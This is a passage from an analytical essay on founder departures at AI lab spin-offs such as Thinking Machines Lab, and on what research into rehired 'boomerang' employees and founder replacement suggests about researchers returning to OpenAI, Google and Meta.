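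The nearest comparison for the first 18 months is SaaStr's *The Brutal Math of Co-Founder Breakups*, an article for software founders that uses Carta's chart to estimate founder departures at 5% to 10% in the first two years. The eleven spin-offs lost 23% of their founders in 18 months, but excluding H and Thinking Machines Lab, their rate was about the same as that of other start-ups. SaaStr confuses the share of founders who leave with the share of teams that lose one, so its figures are only a rough guide.

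The share of companies that lose a founder can be much higher than the share of founders who leave. If every founder has a 20% chance of leaving within three years, independently of the others, a company with two founders has a 36% chance of losing at least one, and a company with six has a 74% chance. AI labs often have large founding teams, so headlines about a lab losing a co-founder would be common even if its founders were no more likely to leave than founders elsewhere.

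Carta's figures are not fully consistent. In *Cofounder Breakups Are Becoming Slightly More Common*, Walker (2025) reports that 20.3% of companies started in 2017 had lost a founder by their fourth year. In *Cofounder Breakups May Be Slightly Declining*, Walker (2026) gives 25.6% for companies started in the same year, using 18,920 start-ups with exactly two founders. If 17.1% of individual founders had left after three years, the share of companies affected should probably be higher than either figure. Differences between the samples may fully explain this. Alternatively, the 17.1% may refer to companies, in which case ordinary founders leave even less often and Thinking Machines Lab is more unusual.

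Separations are common over longer periods. Carta's *Dynamic duos* reports that 25% to 35% of two-founder teams that started between 2016 and 2021 had parted after five years, and that more than 40% of teams that started between 2016 and 2018 had parted within eight years. Walker adds that the data probably miss some of the worst quarrels, because a company that collapses when its founders fall out never records a departure. Departures were most common around 2020 to 2022, when valuations were high and then funding dried up.

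Noam Wasserman's figures are much higher, but they count founders who stopped being chief executive, whether or not they left the company. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their company to its stock-market listing. Many founders who give up the top job stay on in another, as Hassabis did. A founder like Metz, who was never chief executive, would not be counted.

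### What a founder's exit does to the company

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) covers 11,929 venture-backed American companies founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% had replaced at least one founder, and almost 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed at the company in another role. Because companies often change their leaders when they are already in trouble, the paper also separates the effect of the change from the effect of the earlier trouble.

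In a simple comparison, companies that replaced a founder were less likely to go public or achieve a good sale. Ewens and Marx then studied changes to non-compete law in 14 states, which affected how often investors replaced founders but were unrelated to how well the companies were doing. When a state made non-compete agreements easier to enforce, experienced executives found it harder to change employers, so investors had fewer possible replacements and replaced fewer founders. Investors replaced more founders when a state relaxed its law.

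When Ewens and Marx looked only at the variation in replacement that came from these legal changes, the result reversed, and replacing a founder made a listing or an attractive sale more likely. The effect was larger for founders in top executive posts and when the replaced founder left the company altogether. The method assumes that non-compete law affects a start-up's success only through founder replacement. This is a strong assumption, because the law also affects how easily a company can hire engineers and how easily competitors can hire them away.

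That result may be relevant to Zoph, because Murati fired him and immediately gave his job to Soumith Chintala, an experienced colleague who was not a founder. It is much less relevant to Tulloch. Investors replace a founder when they think somebody else would do the job better, whereas a competitor makes an offer because it thinks the founder is very good.

Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, found that among 4,172 Danish start-ups, those that replaced a founding chief executive were much more likely to fail, but the ones that survived grew considerably faster. Chen suggests that replacement happens mostly in very weak companies, whose founders are not up to the job, and in very strong ones that have outgrown their founders.

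Deaths provide a cleaner test because they are seldom caused by how the business is doing. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide studied nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs who died and found large and lasting damage to growth and profits. Among the larger start-ups, the average effect on sales was about 60%. They attribute the damage more to the loss of the entrepreneur's particular qualities than to the disruption of changing leaders.

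The study of deaths is probably the better guide to what happens when a competitor hires a founder. But it may overstate the damage to an AI lab, where a colleague can take over at least part of the work, as Sutskever did at Safe Superintelligence. If Thinking Machines Lab knew from the summer of 2025 that relations with Zoph were going wrong, it also had half a year more notice than a death would give.

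Murati's control of the board may also have reduced the company's value. *The throne vs. the kingdom* (Wasserman, 2016) compared 6,130 American start-ups and found that those whose founders still controlled the board or served as chief executive were significantly less valuable than those whose founders had given up control. This is a correlation, and investors may simply have less power to demand control from a founder famous enough to raise $2 billion without a product.

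### Whether incumbents keep people longer

Verdict describes spin-offs as fragile and incumbents as stable. SignalFire (2025), a venture firm that tracks careers through public data, published the most direct figures on the incumbents' stability. It counted how many of each company's hires were still there at the end of their second year.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
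| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Anthropic, then still a young spin-off, had the highest retention, and Meta, the richest bidder for other companies' founders, had the lowest. If people left at a steady rate, between 72% and 83% of new staff at the three incumbents would still have been there after 18 months. Among the founders of the eleven spin-offs, 77% were still there. Founders were therefore about as likely to stay as an incumbent's ordinary recruits. That is unimpressive for people who had started the company and owned a large part of it, but it doesn't show that incumbents are much better at keeping people.

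SignalFire's figures cover all kinds of staff, though, and they are old. The Anthropic employees in the sample had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so their first two years ended before Meta began bidding in the summer of 2025. SignalFire (2026) gives no retention figures for individual labs, but it puts annual turnover among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%, close to the rate at which founders leave ordinary start-ups.

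Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan reports its results as ratios of arrivals to departures. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined Google DeepMind for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two. In 2025, it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

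These ratios depend on hiring as much as on departures, so they can be misleading about retention. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year. If one hires 200 people and the other 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22, although both are equally good at keeping staff. Meta had the lowest two-year retention of the four labs in SignalFire's data, but two months later Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) called it the "Best in Show" because two engineers were joining for each one who left.

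Zeki also measured how fast the labs grew, so their departure rates can be estimated. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. A lab that starts a year with 100 people, grows at that pace and hires 22 people for each one it loses will hire about 159 and lose 7, or about 4% of its average staff. The same calculation for OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, gives about 14%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates cover several years and the hiring ratios cover only 2025, but they suggest that Anthropic loses a smaller share of its staff than OpenAI and isn't just hiring faster.

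Google DeepMind's losses are more surprising. Kahn remembers the lab boasting that nobody ever left. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, the protein-folding system that earned Hassabis and John Jumper their Nobel Prize, had since left. Jumper went to Anthropic, and his co-authors Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed.

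These authors are probably the closest equivalent at an incumbent to a spin-off's founders, because they are a small group of well-known scientists whom every competitor would like to hire. Thirteen of the 29 left in about five years, or roughly 0.12 exits per person a year. That is faster than ordinary founders leave their companies, but less than a quarter of the rate at Thinking Machines Lab. However, Nolan singles out this team for its heavy losses, so other groups at DeepMind may have kept more of their members.

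Staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they were listed. Other reasons concerned Google itself. DeepMind had delayed publishing some research by six months to keep it from competitors, and people who had joined to do open-ended science found themselves working on products. Nolan (2026) adds in *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* that the Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release dates. Hassabis disputed that the lab was losing its hold on researchers. "We win our fair share of the top talent," he said in June, according to Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*. DeepMind was still hiring about twice as many people as it lost, which supported his claim.

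Meta has lost expensive recruits, including Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple in the summer of 2025, and Jiahui Yu, who came from OpenAI at about the same time.

In August 2026 Google lost Jeff Dean, its chief scientist for AI, to a start-up of his own. Dean had joined in 1999 as about the thirtieth employee and helped build the computer network behind Google's search engine. Three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left with him to found Discovery Loop. According to The Week's *Google* (2026), which summarizes Cade Metz of The New York Times, venture capital and "the chance to run his own company" lured Dean away. Verdict's account of founders drifting back to large companies omits that venture capital also draws some of those companies' best people away.

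Unusually, Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the seed round of Dean's start-up, Discovery Loop. The size of the round is undisclosed. OpenAI is not known to have invested in Thinking Machines Lab, and it rehired Zoph, Metz and Weng. Google's stake gives it a share of Discovery Loop's future value even if Dean never returns, and would reduce the net cost of rehiring him. If Google owned a tenth of the company and paid for a deal like the $2.7 billion one that brought back Noam Shazeer, it could get back up to $270 million as a shareholder.

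## What studies of rehired employees found

Rehired employees usually do the job about as well as they did before, and they initially perform about as well as new hires or slightly better. Studies disagree about whether they leave sooner than other staff. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary companies and sports teams, and none of the main studies is about people who had left to found a competitor.

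### How common rehiring is

Estimates of the share of new hires who are former employees range from about 4% to 35%, mostly because they count different things. The highest comes from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. In *Boomerang hiring makes a comeback*, Richardson (2025) reports that rehired employees made up 35% of new hires on those payrolls in March 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. ADP counts anyone who went inactive on a payroll and later returned, including students who go back to the same summer job. But March has little seasonal hiring, and HR Brew (2025) reports that the figure was the highest for that month since 2018.

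ADP's figure has probably risen less over the long term than Isarta's *Boomerang Employees* suggests. It describes a steady rise from 26% in 2022, but Richardson puts the average since 2018 at 31%, so 2022 was probably an unusually low year.

LinkedIn's figure is much lower. According to Advisory Board (2022), LinkedIn analysed about 32 million members' job histories and found that returns to a former employer made up 4.3% of American job changes in 2021, up from less than 2% in 2010. Studies of single companies fall in between. *In with the Old* (Keller, Kehoe and colleagues, 2021) reports that former employees made up 12.6% of outside hires at a health care company, and the numbers in *Welcome Back* (Arnold, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2020) work out at about 6% for trainee managers at a retailer.

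The best figure for AI engineers comes from Google, where 20% of the AI software engineers hired in 2025 were former employees, a higher share than in previous years, according to TechRadar's *Quite a few of the AI software engineers hired by Google*, citing CNBC. Google would reach 20% without favoring its former staff if one in five suitable engineers outside the company had once worked there. A company that loses more people also has more of them to hire back, and Fortune reported that Google DeepMind's departures had risen sharply relative to its hiring.

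All four co-founders who left Thinking Machines Lab went first to a former employer, a far higher share than in any of these figures. Old ties probably mattered, but less than that share suggests. One reason it is so high is that very few companies could offer them comparable jobs. Of the four main incumbents, Zoph and Metz had each worked at OpenAI and Google, Tulloch at OpenAI and Meta, and Weng, as far as is known, only at OpenAI. If each had picked one of the four at random, the chance of all of them joining a former employer would have been 1 in 32, or 1 in 16 if Zoph and Metz made a single decision.

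### Why people leave and come back

*Gone today but here tomorrow* (Shipp, Furst-Holloway and colleagues, 2014) compared boomerangs with "alumni", who had also quit jobs in professional services but would not return. Boomerangs had left after an average of 3.8 years and alumni after 7.1, according to Arnold and colleagues' summary.

The two groups also gave different reasons for quitting. *Boomerang employees* (Harris and Gardner, 2017) reports that boomerangs were more likely to have left because of a lucrative offer or a personal shock, such as a relative's illness, while alumni were more likely to have grown dissatisfied with the job. The study, which Harris co-wrote, relied on people's memories, and people who returned may remember their first exit more kindly than they felt about it at the time.

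Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders and never went back, which fits this pattern. The return of Zoph, Metz and Weng, who had no public quarrel with the company, also fits. The finding on length of service fits less well, because Tulloch had spent more than eleven years at Meta before he first left.

People who leave dissatisfied do sometimes return. Shazeer left Google in frustration and came back, although it took a $2.7 billion deal. Victor and Efrati report in *AI Boomerang* that the researcher Jacob Devlin left Google for OpenAI after complaining internally about how Google trained its Bard chatbot, and then returned to his old job. Devlin had not founded a company, so he resembles the people in these studies more than Shazeer does.

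*Navigating the boomerang mobility process*, a research review by Dlouhy, Froidevaux and Akkermans (2025), suggests several ways people come to rejoin a former employer. Some plan it from the start, expecting to come back at a higher rank. Others find the new job worse than they had hoped, see one of the two employers change, or change their own priorities. Thinking Machines Lab's failure to raise money in late 2025 would count as a change at the new employer. There is no sign that Zoph or Metz planned to return when they left OpenAI.

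### How well rehires do the job

Employers have two main reasons to expect a former employee to outperform a stranger. They have already seen the person work, so they can choose better. The person also knows how the organization works, including who controls resources and how to win colleagues over, which can take a newcomer two years or more to learn.

Keller and colleagues partly separated these explanations. They compared managers' annual ratings of 2,053 rehires and 10,858 first-time hires at the health care company from 2009 to 2016, adjusting for pay grade, type of work and location. Rehires scored 0.09 standard deviations higher. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rehire did better than about 54% of first-time hires, compared with 50% if rehires had no advantage.

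The rehires' knowledge of the organization seems a more likely explanation for this gap than better selection, though the study cannot rule out other differences between the groups. The company did not show hiring managers a former employee's old ratings, and the 509 rehires for whom Keller and colleagues had earlier ratings had scored slightly below others in the same job before they left.

The advantage was larger, at 12% to 15% of a standard deviation, in jobs that required unusually good relations with colleagues or a lot of administration. It was also larger under long-serving managers and in units with few recent hires, where newcomers probably meet more resistance.

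That last result suggests that AI labs gain less from a rehire's inside knowledge. By Keller and colleagues' estimates, the average advantage would disappear in a unit where the share of staff with under two years' service was about 36 percentage points above the company's norm. If OpenAI's research and engineering staff nearly doubled every year, as Zeki Data's figures suggest, about three-quarters of them had joined in the past two years, so most of what a returning researcher knew about the organization would be out of date.

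Arnold and colleagues found no lead for rehires at the retailer, a large American chain. They compared 1,318 rehires with 20,850 outside recruits and 8,546 people promoted from lower jobs. All started as trainee managers, and supervisors rated them from 1 to 5 each year.

| Average rating | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehires | 3.17 | 3.24 | 3.34 | 3.24 |
| Outside recruits | 3.13 | 3.32 | 3.39 | 3.36 |
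| Internal promotions | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.38 | 3.37 |

The first-year differences are not statistically significant. The other two groups then improved more than the rehires, although only 82 rehires had a rating in the fourth year. Rehires who had originally left by choice did start ahead of both groups, but they lost that lead after the first year. Only the first-year results are relevant to Zoph, Metz and Tulloch, since none of them stayed longer.

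The rehired managers performed much as they had before they left, with an average rating of 3.19 compared with 3.15. But basketball players performed 0.71 standard deviations worse after returning to a former team, Arnold and colleagues calculate from *Employees on the rebound* (Swider, Liu and colleagues, 2017). On a bell curve, the average returning player would fall below about three-quarters of the group's earlier performances. *Employees on the rebound* compared returning professional players with two matched samples of players who had not returned. It found a correlation of 0.37 between a player's performance before and after returning, so his earlier record accounted for about 14% of the variation in his later one.

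Age probably explains part of the fall. The players had been away for an average of 3.7 years, and physical decline matters much more for athletes than for managers or researchers. Harris and Gardner, who worked on the basketball study, write that players who had been away longer performed worse even after allowing for age. Players did better if they had left by choice, if the team had approached them about returning, or if they had gained relevant experience elsewhere.

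The evidence on returning to the same boss is mixed. Arnold and colleagues write that players did better under their old coach, but Dlouhy and colleagues report that Swider's team found no such effect. At the health care company, rehires who returned to their old manager scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than other rehires, but only about 30 people had done so. Zoph and Tulloch did not return to old managers, as Fidji Simo and Alexandr Wang had not managed them before.

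Rehires compare less well with employees who never left. Keller and colleagues matched 266 rehires with employees who had held the same job and stayed. Only 35% of the rehires outperformed their matches. The rehires had also moved up an average of 0.71 pay grades, compared with 1.24 for those who stayed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Boomerang Performance Is on Par With Internal Employees* (2021) describes a study in which rehires performed as well as employees who had never left. Neither study suggests that an employer gains by letting people leave and hiring them back.

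Leaving seems to have hurt AI researchers' careers less. Zoph was a vice president when he first left OpenAI and returned as a vice president in charge of a business.

### Whether rehires leave again

Arnold and colleagues found that rehired managers left at about twice the rate of outside recruits and 2.3 times the rate of managers promoted internally. The differences are smaller in the overall share who left, which was 37% of rehires, 34% of outside recruits and 21% of internal promotions. Both results can be right because the rates account for how long each person was in the data. Rehires probably had less time to leave, since they had to join, quit and return before the study could count them.

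Other studies had different results. Booth-LeDoux, LeDoux and Champagne (2019), in *Employee retention*, found that rehires left at a lower rate than first-time hires. Keller and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two groups quit, but the company they studied fired rehires at 1.33 times the rate of first-time hires. The researchers suggest that managers may be less patient with poor performers who are supposed to know the job already.

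The reasons for the first departure may also remain after an employee is rehired. Arnold and colleagues knew why 324 managers had left each of the two times. Of those who first left for reasons the researchers classed as negative, such as poor work or breaking company rules, 64% left for negative reasons the second time, compared with 38% of the whole group. The pattern was much weaker for neutral reasons, such as personal ones, where the figures were 59% and 52%.

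The clearest AI case is Shazeer, who may have left Google both times because of its bureaucracy. Zoph may have disliked product work at OpenAI both times, but that is speculation.

Time away may matter too. Dlouhy and colleagues note that in Booth-LeDoux's study, rehires who left again had been away for less time than those who stayed. A short absence gives the employer little time to fix whatever drove the person out. Zoph had been away from OpenAI for about 16 months, Tulloch from Meta for two years and Shazeer from Google for nearly three. Those who had been away longer also stayed longer after returning, but with only three people, that could easily be chance.

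The AI returns look more like Arnold's result than Booth-LeDoux's. Six co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab and Character.AI have returned to a former employer, Zoph twice. By early December 2026, those seven returns had lasted just under seven years in total, and four had ended. That is about 0.6 departures per year of work, roughly three to five times the rate that SignalFire's retention figures imply for ordinary recruits at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. However, SignalFire's figures are older, and people with several large offers may leave an employer quickly whether or not they have worked there before.

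### How rehires affect their colleagues

A rehired employee can be worth more or less to an employer than individual performance suggests. UC Davis describes a study of basketball players who returned to former teams between 1996 and 2019. Dlouhy and colleagues report that returning players helped their team-mates more than newcomers did, but that former colleagues were less likely to help them in return. They also cite a 2025 baseball study in which rehiring improved teams' results because the players already knew one another's abilities.

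Another 2025 study in their review suggests a drawback of rehiring. Employees at a professional-services firm were more likely to leave if their mentor had left and come back. The mentor's example may have shown them that leaving need not be permanent. Similarly, an OpenAI researcher who watched Zoph leave, help found a company worth billions on paper and return to a senior job might have less reason to fear a start-up's failure. Rehiring founders could therefore encourage more spin-offs.

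### Founders, pay and small numbers

The people in the company studies had ordinary jobs and pay. Keller and colleagues' comparison left out executive grades, and every rehire had applied for an advertised job. More than half of those whose first exit was on record had lost their jobs through layoffs or the sale of a business. Nobody had offered them millions of dollars to return, and they had not spent their time away running a competitor. Founders may find it harder to take orders again, or they may have learned things that make them more valuable, but these studies cannot show which.

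Basketball is most like the market for AI researchers, because teams compete for a few famous people whose work outsiders can judge. But players sign contracts for fixed terms, and the league limits what teams can pay. A player who is unhappy after five months cannot simply join another team the way Zoph could join Google.

The studies also offer little evidence on whether a rehire is worth a very high price. Benson Rosen, one of Shipp's co-authors, told UNC Kenan-Flagler that companies see rehiring as a way to recover the cost of training and replacing people. That saving is small compared with a pay package of tens of millions of dollars. Harris and Gardner warn that returning employees usually want more than they earned when they left, and that companies often overpay when they hire from outside.

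Performance ratings also don't measure what an incumbent gains by hiring a researcher away from a competitor. If disrupting Murati's fundraising was one of OpenAI's aims, it could have considered Zoph's hire a success even though he soon left.

There are also too few AI boomerangs to test most of these findings. So far, four co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab and Character.AI have returned to former employers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage as small as the one Keller and colleagues found, a study with equal groups would need about 1,900 rehires and 1,900 newcomers. Detecting a difference in departure rates as large as the one at the retailer would take only about 65 departures across two equal groups.
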